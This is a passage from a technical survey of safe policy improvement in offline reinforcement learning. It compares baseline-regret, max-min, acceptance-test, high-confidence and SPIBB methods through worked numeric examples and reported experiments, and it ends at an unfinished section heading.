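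Max-min also prefers the rival here, since its worst-case return is −9 and the baseline's is −10. But suppose a third policy always returns −8. Max-min now chooses that policy, which earns −8 in the good outcome, where the baseline would have earned 10. The third policy's worst-case improvement is therefore −8 − 10 = −18, so the baseline-regret objective still chooses the rival.

The uncertainty cancels completely only if both policies reach the uncertain state equally often. Suppose the rival reaches it with probability q and otherwise earns nothing more. Its improvement is then 1 − 10(1 − q) if the outcome is good and 1 + 10(1 − q) if it is bad. At q = 0.95, the rival is guaranteed an improvement of at least 0.5 and at most 1.5, even though the baseline's return differs by 20 between the two outcomes. Below q = 0.9, the worst-case improvement is negative, so maximizing it selects the baseline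 over the rival.

Cancellation allows a policy to improve on the baseline in some states and copy it in others. Suppose the clinic has thousands of records showing that the strong dose is better for a common condition, but only a dozen records for a rare one. A policy that changes the dose only for the common condition treats the rare condition exactly as the baseline does. Uncertainty about the rare condition then matters only to the extent that the new dose changes how many patients develop it. Petrik and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods that either adopt a learned policy everywhere or return the baseline unchanged.

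A similar effect appears when a program estimates how much better one action is than a policy's average. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, call this difference the advantage and give its error variance. If the estimated values of the actions have independent errors with variances σ²(a), the variance for action a is

(1 − π(a))² σ²(a) + Σ_{b≠a} π(b)² σ²(b).

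Suppose two actions have equal variance σ² and the policy takes one of them 90% of the time. The variance of that action's advantage is only 0.02σ², a standard deviation of about a seventh of σ, because most of the action's error appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. Jiang and Xie add that optimizing a difference can be numerically more stable than optimizing a return.

### When a random choice guarantees more

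The baseline-regret objective sometimes requires a randomized policy, even for a rectangular set, where max-min never does because its recursion picks a single best action in each state. In Example 4 of Petrik and colleagues, the first choice is between options A and B. Option B returns 2 for certain. Option A leads to a second choice, between returns of 2 and 3, in one model and to a return of 1 in the other. The baseline takes A and then, if it reaches the second choice, takes the return of 2.

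| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Worst-case improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: A, then 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, then 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Half "A, then 3", half B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Taking the 3 helps only in model 1, and switching to B helps only in model 2. If the designer commits to either change, the adversary can pick the model where that change gains nothing. Choosing between the two changes with a fair coin gains half a point on average in either model. The adversary knows the odds but must choose the model before the coin lands, so it can't avoid this gain. If the designer takes A with probability p, the guaranteed average improvement is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at p = 1/2.

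No deterministic policy guarantees any improvement over the baseline in this example, so no fixed multiple of the best deterministic guarantee can match the guarantee from randomizing. Petrik and colleagues state this as a theorem. A clinic still doesn't have to assign treatments at random. If the baseline is deterministic, a search among deterministic policies includes it, and the safety proof still holds. But restricting the search can reduce the guaranteed improvement, and in this example it eliminates the entire half point.

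### How far the result can fall short of the best policy

Let π* be the best policy in the true model. The true improvement of π_S is at least its worst-case improvement, which in turn is at least that of π*. It follows that

ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π_S, P*) ≤ [ ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*) ] − min_{ξ∈Ξ} [ ρ(π*, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ].

The right-hand side is how much the worst case understates the improvement from π*. For max-min, the corresponding quantity was how much the worst case understated a return.

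Theorem 5 of Petrik and colleagues expresses this in terms of the error function. With ē(π) again standing for the average error along the path of π, the bound is

ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π_S, P*) ≤ min{ [ 2γR_max / (1 − γ)² ] · [ ē(π*) + ē(π_B) ], ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*) }.

The term ē(π*) measures how poor the data are along the best policy's path. If the log rarely contains the actions the best policy would take, that policy's advantage is hard to establish. The term ē(π_B) measures the same for the baseline's path. It appears because an improvement over the baseline is hard to establish when the baseline's return is uncertain. The last expression in the minimum is the baseline's shortfall from the best policy, so it restates that π_S is safe.

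With little data, that last expression is usually the smaller one. The threshold at γ = 0.95 is about 0.053, as in the bound on max-min's loss, but here the two errors together have to stay below it.

The proof separates the error for π* from the error for the baseline by letting the adversary choose a different model for each, so the errors no longer cancel. In the example with returns of 11 and −9, the rival is the best policy, and it improves on the baseline by 1 in every model. Its worst-case improvement therefore equals its true improvement, and π_S earns as much as the best policy. With separate models, the same calculation allows a loss of 20. The actual shortfall can be much smaller than the error terms.

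Petrik and colleagues also show by example that the bound is tight. In the true model the baseline returns 1 and an alternative returns 1 + 2ε, while in another model of Ξ both return 1 + ε. The alternative's worst-case improvement is 0, the same as the baseline's, so the two tie. A designer who breaks the tie by keeping the baseline gives up 2ε of return. Laroche and colleagues formulate a criterion that would break some ties differently. They maximize the return in the estimated model P̂, provided the policy falls short of the baseline by at most ζ in every model of Ξ. With ζ = 0, that criterion selects the alternative whenever its return in P̂ is higher than the baseline's.

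For general sets of models, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a bound with the same two parts. The loss to any comparison policy π_cp is at most a constant times

[ √C(π_cp) + √C(π_B) ] · [ V_max / (1 − γ) ] · √[ log(|M| / δ) / n ],

where |M| is the number of models under consideration, n is again the number of logged transitions and C again measures coverage, with C(π_B) = 1 if the baseline produced the log. This bound requires a well-chosen width for the uncertainty set. Safety requires only that the set be wide enough to contain P*, so a designer who is unsure of the right width can err on the wide side and lose only improvement.

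### One model for two policies

Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for rectangular sets. The adversary's part, finding the worst model for one fixed candidate, is already hard.

When only one policy's return matters, the adversary can work backward through the states, choosing the transitions with the worst future return in each. With two policies, it tries to lower the candidate's return and raise the baseline's. In states where the two take different actions, a rectangular set lets it choose transitions separately for each action. Where they take the same action, one choice applies to both policies. The best choice there depends on how often each policy reaches the state, which depends on the adversary's choices in other states. Sharing the uncertainty between the policies makes the comparison fairer, but it is harder to compute because the problem no longer splits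 into small independent ones.

The proof turns a logical formula into a decision problem in which the adversary's choices stand for "true" and "false". The candidate's return is lowest when every clause of the formula contains a true term, and the baseline's return is highest when the terms agree with a single assignment of values to the variables. The adversary can achieve both at once only if some assignment makes the whole formula true, and deciding whether one exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

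NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and some useful cases are easy. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers one-step decisions such as whom to enroll in job training. Unrecorded factors, such as motivation, may have influenced both who enrolled and what they earned later, so the data give only a range for the effect of training. If the effect can vary separately for each group of people and there are no limits on who may enroll, the worst-case improvement is a sum over groups, and the designer can decide each group separately. For a group that the baseline does not train, the best choice is to leave it untrained if the effect on earnings is between −$200 and $900, but to train it if the range is $100 to $900.

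An approximate solution can also be good enough if only the search over policies is approximate. Every policy with a worst-case improvement of at least zero is safe, so an incomplete search over policies may only make the improvement smaller. An incomplete search over models is more dangerous because it can miss the model in which the candidate does worst relative to the baseline, which makes the computed improvement too high. Versions of the method that use neural networks have this risk because they do both searches approximately.

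### Treating the baseline's transitions as known

Petrik and colleagues build their approximate algorithm on the case in which the baseline's transitions are known exactly and the problem reduces to max-min. They replace the error function e by

ẽ(x, a) = 0 if a = π_B(x), and ẽ(x, a) = e(x, a) otherwise,

and then solve the max-min problem over the smaller set that ẽ defines. The algorithm still allows for errors about every other action, but it takes the estimates for the baseline's actions as exact.

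They give two reasons for this. The baseline often produced the data, so the estimates for its actions should be good. Errors in those estimates also often affect the baseline and the new policy alike, so they have little effect on the difference between the two. The second reason applies fully to the example with returns of 11 and −9, where the algorithm finds the better policy whichever value it assumes for the shared outcome. The algorithm also avoids max-min's mistake in the 20-step procedure, because it treats the baseline's estimated return as exact.

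But the algorithm loses the strict guarantee, because the safety proof requires P* to be in the uncertainty set. The smaller set contains P* only if the estimates for the baseline's actions are exactly right, which essentially never happens with a finite log.

The loss can be serious when a new policy leads to states that the baseline rarely visits. Suppose the baseline earns a known return of 6 from the usual starting state. Another action is known to lead to a rare state, where the baseline's action gives a reward of 10 with a true probability of 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The log contains two samples of the baseline's action in the rare state. With probability 0.09, both have a reward of 10. The algorithm then treats the return as exactly 10, switches, and earns 3 on average instead of 6. It therefore does worse than the baseline in 9% of logs, although the designer may have set δ at 5%.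 The exact objective keeps the baseline in this case because two samples rule out very few models, and Ξ still includes some in which the rare state's return is close to zero.

Petrik and colleagues do not bound this loss, but a lemma in their appendix leads to a bound. Let P̃ be the model that matches P̂ on the baseline's actions and P* on all others. If P* is in the original set Ξ, then P̃ is in the smaller one, so the algorithm's policy π̃ does at least as well as the baseline in P̃. The lemma limits how much each policy's return can change between P̃ and P*, which gives

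ρ(π̃, P*) ≥ ρ(π_B, P*) − [ γR_max / (1 − γ)² ] · [ ē_B(π̃) + ē(π_B) ].

Here ē_B(π̃) is the average error along the path of π̃, counting the error as zero wherever π̃ departs from the baseline's action. The guarantee is no longer strict but holds up to a tolerance ζ, whose size depends on how well the log covers the baseline's actions, both in the states the baseline visits and in those the new policy visits. Like Theorem 5, this bound ignores cancellation, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

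Laroche and colleagues object that the assumption is very restrictive. In all their experiments, the baseline takes every action in every state with some probability. If the algorithm treats every action the baseline ever takes as known, ẽ is zero everywhere and only P̂ remains in the set. The method then amounts to Basic RL, which assumes the estimated model is correct. In the earlier example, where one treatment accounted for 388 of the 400 visits to a condition and each of the others for 4, it would treat averages over 4 visits as exact. They left the algorithm out of their comparisons partly for this reason, but also because they considered its safety hard to assess by experiment and because the acceptance test they thought it needed always failed.

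The objection is correct for such baselines, but it applies to the approximation and not to the objective, whose safety proof also holds for randomized baselines. Petrik and colleagues also define the algorithm only for a deterministic baseline. The log of a deterministic baseline, however, has no data on any other action, so it leaves almost no room for a guaranteed improvement. Data on the alternatives have to come from elsewhere, such as a trial or an earlier policy. In one of Petrik and colleagues' test problems, a uniformly random policy collects data on every action. The baseline's actions are then measured no better than the rest, so the first of the two reasons for setting the errors of the baseline's actions to zero no longer applies.

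## Acceptance tests and a ranking of methods by conservatism

Finding the policy with the highest worst-case improvement is NP-hard. Petrik and colleagues describe a cheaper procedure as the standard one: solve the max-min problem, then put the resulting policy π_R into service only if

min_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π_R, ξ) > max_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π_B, ξ).

Under this *acceptance test*, the clinic keeps its baseline policy unless the new policy's lowest return over Ξ exceeds the baseline's highest return over Ξ.

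The test makes max-min safe. As long as P* is in Ξ, a policy that passes satisfies

ρ(π_B, P*) ≤ max_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π_B, ξ) < min_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π_R, ξ) ≤ ρ(π_R, P*),

and a policy that fails never reaches a patient. The clinic that was about to give up a treatment worth between 2 and 10 for a certain 3 now compares 3 with 10 and stays. In the 20-step procedure, the operator compares the 0.10 for stopping with the baseline's best case, which is 1, and continues.

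### Good policies that fail the test

The test also rejects good policies, including the baseline itself, whose lowest return can't exceed its own highest. Even if the test allowed ties, the baseline would pass only if its return were the same in every model in Ξ. The rival that earns 11 or −9 also fails, because its lowest return, −9, is below the baseline's highest, 10, even though it beats the baseline by 1 in both models. Multiplying all the rewards in that example by 1,000 raises the lost improvement to 1,000, so there is no general limit on how much improvement the test can give up.

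Rearranging the inequality shows how large an improvement has to be to pass. Let u(π) again be the amount by which the worst case understates the return of π, and let o(π_B) be the amount by which the best case overstates the baseline's. Then π_R passes exactly when

ρ(π_R, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*) > u(π_R) + o(π_B).

The true improvement must exceed the sum of two errors, even if both errors come from the same unknown fact.

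In the 20-step procedure, the baseline's estimated chance of failure is 1% at each step. The L1 bound can't rule out a chance of zero until the log has about 33,000 visits to each step. Until then, the baseline's best-case return is 1, the highest any policy can have, so no policy can pass the test. Without the test, max-min stops making its mistake in this example after about 340 visits. On Laroche and colleagues' five-by-five grid, the tested max-min method likewise returned the baseline every time the log had fewer than 50,000 trajectories.

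Maximizing worst-case return without an acceptance test may produce a policy that performs worse than the baseline. If the test is added, the method may never replace the baseline.

A more lenient test would check the finished policy's worst-case improvement, accepting π_R if ρ(π_R, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) is at least zero in every model of Ξ. This test is also safe, but it is NP-hard in general, and it can only accept or reject the policy that max-min chose for its worst-case return. When both the rival and the certain −8 are available, max-min selects the −8, so the lenient test keeps the baseline and misses the rival's guaranteed improvement.

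### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that an acceptance test can work directly from complete runs, without a model of the environment. The user chooses a floor ρ₋ and a failure probability δ, and the method ensures that the chance of returning a policy whose true return is below the floor is at most δ. It reweights the logged runs to estimate a new policy's return, then computes a lower confidence bound on that return.

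The method uses a fifth of the runs to find one candidate and the other four fifths to test it, because searching and testing on the same data would invalidate the confidence level. If two bad policies each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%, and a search usually compares far more than two. If the candidate fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

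Among the policies that it predicts will pass the test, the search picks the one with the highest predicted return. If there are none, it picks the one with the highest predicted lower bound. With few runs, this tends to select a policy that looks excellent on the training data and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore also tried restricting the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, using cross-validation to choose the proportions. In a half-and-half mixture, an action that the old policy took 40% of the time would be taken between 20% and 70% of the time.

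Thomas and colleagues compared three lower bounds. The first is a concentration inequality that makes no false assumptions about the distribution of the reweighted returns. The other two are Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, and a bootstrap, which estimates the average's distribution by resampling. They call methods that use the t-test or the bootstrap "semi-safe", because each relies on an assumption that is reasonable but not strictly true. In a simulation with a heavy-tailed distribution and an allowed error rate of 5%, the concentration inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials at any sample size, while the bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5%.

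A bound that is allowed to fail 5% of the time but never does is wider than necessary. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the concentration inequality never led to a policy change with 50 logged runs. It needed 900 runs to produce an improvement, or 400 with the mixtures. Across all three bounds, the method wrongly accepted no policies on two problems and less than 0.6% of policies on Mountain Car.

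The test's weak point is its floor, ρ₋. In the experiments, ρ₋ is an estimate of the initial policy's return, but the test treats it as exact, so the guarantee applies to the floor rather than the baseline's true return. If the floor is the average of 100 runs of the 20-step procedure, its standard error is about 0.04. The floor could easily be 0.04 too low, and a policy slightly worse than the baseline could then pass even if the test makes no error. With thousands of runs, this matters much less.

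Thomas and colleagues also describe a version for repeated use, which collects new runs with the policies it has accepted and then tests again. The paper limits the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds to 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this limit to kδ. If a clinic runs the test ten times at δ = 0.05, the correction raises the limit from 10% to 50%.

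### Putting one bound on the difference

Other tests allow for uncertainty about the deployed policy's return but bound the two policies' returns separately. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) compares a lower bound on the new policy's reward with an upper bound on the deployed policy's. Each bound fails with probability at most δ, so the chance of a bad deployment is at most 2δ. No bad deployment occurred across many repetitions, and the paper calls its guarantee fairly loose.

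Much of this looseness disappears if the test bounds the difference between the returns. Suppose a log records a one-step decision between two treatments, assigned by coin toss, and every outcome is close to 0.5. To estimate a policy's value, the reweighting counts a record as 2 × 0.5 = 1 if the patient received the treatment the policy would have chosen, and as 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation per record is 0.5 for each policy. With separate bounds, the improvement must exceed a multiple of (0.5 + 0.5)/√n = 1/√n.

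If the new policy agrees with the baseline on 90% of patients, those patients' records count equally for both policies and contribute zero to the difference. Each remaining record contributes 1 or −1, so the standard deviation of the difference is √0.1, or about 0.32. At the same confidence level, separate bounds need about ten times as much data as a bound on the difference to detect the same improvement.

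The same subtraction works for complete runs from the baseline. If a run has return R and the new policy's weight for it is w, the average of R(w − 1) estimates the improvement directly. When the new policy is close to the baseline, w is usually close to 1 and the terms are small. Thomas and colleagues instead bound the average of Rw and compare the bound with the floor.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests the difference for one-step decisions about whether to treat a patient. The learner can also abstain, which during training earns the value of a random guess plus a small bonus. It first finds the policy with the highest estimated value, then collects other policies that do nearly as well, and may abstain for patients on whom these policies disagree. Before deployment, the method replaces every abstention with the baseline's decision, so the resulting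 candidate departs from current practice only where the learner did not abstain.

The size of the bonus controls how much of the baseline survives. Sawarni and colleagues train one candidate for each of five bonuses, from 0 to 0.20, and test them in that order on separate data. They accept the first whose lower bound

V̂(π) − V̂(π_B) − z · σ̂ / √n_test

is above zero, where V̂ is the estimated value and σ̂ the estimated standard deviation of the per-patient differences. To allow for five attempts, each test uses δ/5 in place of δ. At δ = 0.05 this raises z from 1.64 to 2.33, so the margin is about 40% wider than for a single test.

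Their simulations used five patient features, two of which determined the effect of treatment, and logs of 200 to 5,000 patients. One set of simulations varied the noise in the outcomes, and the other varied the gap between the baseline and the best policy. (The main text gives 100 repetitions per setting and the appendix gives 500.) Over more than 2,000 repetitions, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more patients, it also improved on the baseline more often than the two versions of high-confidence policy improvement they tried. With 500 or fewer, a simpler method did better. It takes the policy with the highest estimated value and tests its difference from the baseline once. The wider margin for five attempts may partly explain this. The bound relies on a normal approximation, so Thomas and colleagues would call the method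 semi-safe.

*SNPL* (2025) handles many candidates and several outcomes at once. It adds random noise while narrowing down the candidates, so that the selection doesn't depend too closely on the data. It then computes joint lower bounds on the changes in all the outcomes that must not get worse. It picks the candidate with the highest estimated value on the main goal among those whose lower bounds are all above zero, or returns the baseline if there are none. Its safety theorem is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of large samples.

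### Deriving the ranking

Bounding the difference is also what separates the baseline-regret objective from tested max-min. For any policy π, let ξ′ be the model in which its improvement over the baseline is smallest. In that model, π earns at least its own worst case, and the baseline earns at most its own best case. Therefore

min_ξ [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ] ≥ min_ξ ρ(π, ξ) − max_ξ ρ(π_B, ξ).

This holds for every policy, so it also holds after maximizing both sides over π. The left side is then the improvement that the baseline-regret objective certifies, and the right side is the margin by which the max-min policy passes its test, which is negative if it fails. Since a failed test leaves the baseline in place with a certified improvement of zero, the baseline-regret objective always certifies at least as much improvement as the max-min policy with its test.

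The two sides can be far apart. Suppose the baseline's technique for the first step of the 20-step procedure failed in 40 of 100 trials and a new technique failed in none, while the other 19 steps are unchanged. Under the L1 bound, the old technique's chance of failure is at least 21.7% and the new one's is at most 18.3%. The new technique is therefore better in every model, and because the remaining steps are the same for both policies, the worst-case improvement is positive. It is only about 0.0006 because few runs get through the later steps in the worst model. If each policy is evaluated in a separate model, the new policy's worst case is 0.014 and the baseline's best case is 0.78. The margin is then −0.77, so the test rejects the change even though its estimated improvement is 0.33.

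A third method that Petrik and colleagues analyze avoids the adversary altogether. It keeps the estimated transitions P̂ and subtracts a penalty from every reward:

r̃(x, a) = r(x, a) − [ γR_max / (1 − γ) ] · e(x, a).

A program can solve this *reward-adjusted* model as an ordinary MDP. The penalty is large enough to cover an error that sends patients from the best conceivable state to the worst, whether or not such states exist or are within reach. Every policy's return in the adjusted model is therefore at most its worst-case return over Ξ. With the same acceptance test as before, the three certified improvements line up:

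baseline regret ≥ tested max-min ≥ tested reward-adjusted.

The penalties are very large. At γ = 0.95, the clinic would subtract 19 · R_max · e(x, a) each month. After 100 visits to a condition-treatment pair, that is more than 13 times the largest possible monthly score, and it takes about 1.8 million visits to fall to a tenth of that score. On their grid, Laroche and colleagues calculated that the theoretical penalty was about 100/√N, where N is the number of visits. The penalty that worked best was 0.003/√N, which is about 33,000 times smaller and no longer provides the guarantee.

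Two less cautious methods rank above these three. The approximate algorithm for baseline regret treats the baseline's transitions as exact, which leaves a smaller set of models, and treating the estimated model as exact leaves only P̂. The worst case over a smaller set can't be worse, so the computed improvement is at least as large. But P* is almost never in these smaller sets, so neither method's computed improvement is a guaranteed lower bound on the true improvement.

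The ranking is about what a method can certify, not what its policy will earn. Petrik and colleagues prove the same bound on the shortfall from the optimal policy for all three certified methods. A lower certificate can even belong to the better policy, as in this case with two models and a choice between two replacements:

| | Return in the true model | Return in the other model | Worst-case return | Worst-case improvement |
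|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy X | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Policy Y | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Max-min picks X, which passes the test at 4 against 1 and has a certified improvement of 3. The baseline-regret objective picks Y, with a certified improvement of 3.5. In the true model X earns 6 and Y earns 3.5. (Randomizing between X and Y changes the numbers but not the order.)

### Copying the baseline where the counts are low

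In SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, Laroche and colleagues choose a threshold N∧ and mark every state-action pair with fewer visits. In each state, the new policy must take each marked action with the same probability as the baseline. Within that restriction, it maximizes the return in the estimated model, without an adversary or an acceptance test.

In one example from the SPIBB paper, the baseline takes four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the actions' estimated values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The log has too little data on the first and fourth actions. SPIBB therefore keeps their probabilities at 0.1 and 0.2, even though the fourth has the highest estimated value, and gives the remaining 0.7 to the third, the better of the two with enough data. A variant may also take actions with too little data less often than the baseline does, and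 here it would move the first action's 0.1 to the third. The variant did better in most of the paper's experiments but has no safety guarantee.

The proof for the main version groups decisions together. After each choice that has enough data, the new policy may pass through marked actions, and there it behaves just as the baseline did. The choice and the baseline behavior that follows it can count as one long action, and the log contains at least N∧ samples of each. This requires that the baseline produced the log. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy then falls short of the baseline by at most

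ζ = [ 4V_max / (1 − γ) ] · √[ (2 / N∧) · log( 2|X| |A| 2^|X| / δ ) ] − [ ρ(π, P̂) − ρ(π_B, P̂) ].

The last bracket is the estimated improvement, which reduces the tolerance. The first term is very large unless the threshold N∧ is also large. For the clinic, it drops below 2V_max, the largest possible difference between two returns, only when the threshold is above about 82,000 visits. Laroche and colleagues ran their grid with thresholds between 5 and 100. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues tested the bounds of the provably safe methods empirically in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) and concluded that they become useful only with huge amounts of data. *More for Less* (2023) derives tighter guarantees, so a lower threshold gives the same tolerance.

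Not every published guarantee in this family holds. Soft-SPIBB, the method of Nadjahi and colleagues, allows small departures from the baseline even for uncertain actions. Its safety proof assumes that the average error at the next step is less than 1/γ times the current error. Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption can fail for any γ between 0 and 1. For example, if a state with 200 visits leads to two others with equal probability, each gets about 100 visits, and the error there is about 1.41 times as large. At γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only about 1.05. Scholl and colleagues then prove safety for a modified version of the method.

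If the baseline is deterministic, its log has no data on any other action, so SPIBB returns the baseline however long the log is.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

Authors call most of these methods conservative, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

A method can be conservative in three senses. It can be *pessimistic about return*, planning for a return far below what a policy will probably earn. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) use the word this way in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* when they say that uncertainty sets built from confidence regions are often very large and lead to overly conservative policies. A method can also be *reluctant to leave the baseline*, which is what Laroche and colleagues mean when they say that SPIBB gets more conservative as N∧ increases. Finally, its *certified improvement can be small*, which is what Petrik and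 colleagues mean when they call the test with separate models more conservative than their objective.

Max-min without the acceptance test is extremely pessimistic but not at all reluctant to leave the baseline. In the original 20-step procedure, it leaves at the first step because it is so pessimistic about the baseline's return. Its margin in the acceptance test is 0.10 − 1 = −0.90, so it certifies no improvement. Adding the test doesn't change its pessimism but makes it extremely reluctant to leave the baseline. The baseline-regret objective doesn't penalize a low return when the baseline's would be equally low, and it certifies the largest improvement that Ξ allows.

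Reducing pessimism doesn't by itself prevent a method from doing worse than the baseline. Lobo and colleagues maximize a weighted sum of the average return over plausible models and the average over the worst few percent of them, with weight λ on the latter. In the clinic example, the current treatment returns between 2 and 10, with all values equally likely. Its overall average is 6, and its average over the worst 5% is 2.2. The clinic keeps this treatment if λ is below about 0.79 and switches to the one that always returns 3 if λ is higher. The formula doesn't compare policies with the baseline, so the clinic's safety depends on the choice of λ.

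Scholl and colleagues similarly divide methods into those that lower the value of uncertain actions and those that restrict which policies the search may return. Lowering values favors the actions the log covers best, which may not be the ones the baseline takes, while restricting policies ties the result directly to the baseline.

### The methods side by side

The first column of the table gives each method's place by the improvement that it computes from the same Ξ, with the largest first.

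| Place | Method | Guarantee relative to the baseline | With little data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, not certified | Estimated model at face value | None | Follows chance results in small samples |
| 2, not certified | Baseline regret, approximate | Up to a tolerance that depends on the data about the baseline's actions | Stays close to the baseline, but may trust a few samples of its actions |
| 3 | Baseline regret, exact | At least the baseline's return | Returns the baseline or a policy that beats it throughout Ξ |
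| 4 | Worst-case return, tested | At least the baseline's return | Almost always returns the baseline |
| 5 | Reward-adjusted model, tested | At least the baseline's return | Almost always returns the baseline |
| None | Worst-case return, untested | At least the baseline's worst case | May leave the baseline for something worse |
| None | High-confidence policy improvement | At least the floor ρ₋ | Finds no solution, so the baseline stays |
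| None | SPIBB | Up to the tolerance ζ | Copies the baseline |

The order of the five numbered places is proved by the two inequalities above and the fact that a smaller set gives the adversary fewer options. The entries in the guarantee column are also proved, and each holds with probability at least 1 − δ, although high-confidence policy improvement needs the concentration inequality for a strict guarantee.

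In the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, the acceptance tests for max-min and for the reward-adjusted model failed every time, so the researchers compared both methods without the test. They ran high-confidence policy improvement at a confidence level of only 10%, which gave the best compromise between average return and safety. We can therefore learn little from these results about the versions of the three methods that have useful guarantees.

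High-confidence policy improvement has no fixed place in the ranking because it doesn't use Ξ, and a test on complete runs can sometimes certify an improvement that no method based on Ξ can. For example, a log might contain 1,000 runs of a 20-step baseline that fails 3% of the time at each step, and 1,000 runs of an alternative that uses a different technique at every step and fails 0.1% of the time. About 54% of the baseline's runs succeed, compared with 98% of the alternative's. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the two averages, certifies an improvement of at least 0.35 with 95% confidence. But the L1 bound at each step still allows a model in which the baseline never fails. No policy can beat the baseline in that model, so even the exact baseline-regret objective cannot certify any improvement.

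## What the experiments on small problems found

Researchers run the methods on small problems whose true model they know, so they can measure each policy's actual return. Most of this evidence comes from two studies. Petrik and colleagues compared their approximate baseline-regret algorithm with max-min, but they kept the acceptance test on max-min. Laroche and colleagues reported max-min without the test, which shows how it performs by itself, but they didn't run a baseline-regret method.

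### A customer grid and a battery

The first problem in Petrik and colleagues' paper simulates customers using a website. Its 36 states form a grid, with 12 columns for the stages of the interaction and three rows for the customer's overall satisfaction. The reward depends only on the column. It rises from −1 to 3, drops to −3 and then rises to 5 in the last column. Two actions move the customer one column left or right, and two others change the row. The left and right actions can fail and send the customer to a random column. Every customer starts in the first row, where these actions fail 90% of the time. They fail 20% of the time in the second row and 30% in the third.

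The baseline is the best policy that doesn't observe the rows. Nothing in it favors moving a customer out of the first row, so a policy that observes the rows could improve on it a lot.

Petrik and colleagues collected data with a uniformly random policy and then ran four methods: solving the estimated model for its best policy, the approximate baseline-regret algorithm, and the max-min and reward-adjusted methods with their acceptance tests. They plotted each method's improvement over the baseline, averaged over 40 runs, against the number of samples.

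With few samples, the approximate baseline-regret algorithm did significantly better than the other three. It kept the baseline's action where the model error was large and changed it only where the error was small. Trusting the estimated model could produce a policy significantly worse than the baseline, especially with few samples. The reward-adjusted method was extremely conservative.

The grid results show how much improvement the test gives up by replacing a doubtful max-min policy with the baseline. Because of this replacement, they do not show max-min losing to the baseline. At 95% confidence, the L1 bound for 36 states rules out no distribution until an action has been tried 17 times in a state. Even if samples are spread evenly over the 144 state-action pairs, reaching 17 for each pair takes about 2,400 samples.

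The second problem is the battery whose owner buys and sells energy. The baseline is the best policy for a realistic simplification of the problem, with three price levels instead of ten. Low prices are more common than high ones, so the log has much better data on some price levels than on others. In results averaged over five runs, the approximate algorithm again did best in most cases.

The battery is an odd test of that algorithm, though. The owner's actions don't affect prices, yet the algorithm treats the next price change as known exactly if the owner follows the baseline and as uncertain otherwise. It therefore penalizes every departure from the baseline at prices with little data. That may be a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't cancel shared uncertainty, as the exact objective is meant to.

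Both experiments are also too small to measure safety. Their results are averages, which can be good even when some runs fall below the baseline. Even if none of the 40 grid runs had fallen below it, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. With five runs, it could be as high as 45%.

### A five-by-five grid with one reward

Laroche and colleagues ran far more repetitions. In their grid, an agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns 1 on reaching the top right corner and 0 on every other step. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5%, and to each side 10%. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the return depends only on how soon the agent arrives. The baseline's return of 0.4 corresponds to about 18 moves, and the optimal return of 0.6 to about 10.

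The experiments used 100,000 logs of each size, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, and trained every method on each log. The reported results are the average return over all runs and the average over the worst 1%, or 1,000 runs. The second measure is stricter than the usual safety condition. A method that falls below the baseline in 4% of runs satisfies that condition at δ = 0.05, but its average over the worst 1% can still be very low.

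| Method | Average return | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic RL | Above the baseline, well below the optimum | Very poor, at times even with large logs |
| Max-min, untested | Below Basic RL | Too low to appear on the graph |
| Reward-adjusted, tuned and untested | Among the best two | Catastrophic runs with small logs |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Slightly above Basic RL with large logs | Nearly safe |
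| SPIBB | Close behind the best two | Slightly behind its variant |
| SPIBB, variant | Among the best two | Above the baseline |

Basic RL, which treats the estimated model as correct, did not improve steadily as the logs grew. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large log may contain only one or two examples of them, and an example that turned out well by chance can distort the whole policy.

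The max-min policies did even worse when used without the acceptance test. They stayed in the center of the grid, where the log had the most data, instead of moving toward the goal. With the test, the method always returned the baseline at these log sizes.

The comparison allowed less tuning for max-min than for the other methods. Laroche and colleagues searched for the best setting of each method, and for the reward penalty they tried values from 0.0001 to 100. For max-min they varied only δ, from 0.05 to 1, and saw little effect. Moving δ across that range, from 95% confidence to none, narrows the L1 set by only about 6%. Max-min therefore always had a very wide set, while the other methods could be run far from their theoretical settings. The experiment is good evidence against max-min with such wide sets, but weak evidence against max-min with a set tuned as freely as the other methods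 were.

### Did the robust policy have a reason to stay put?

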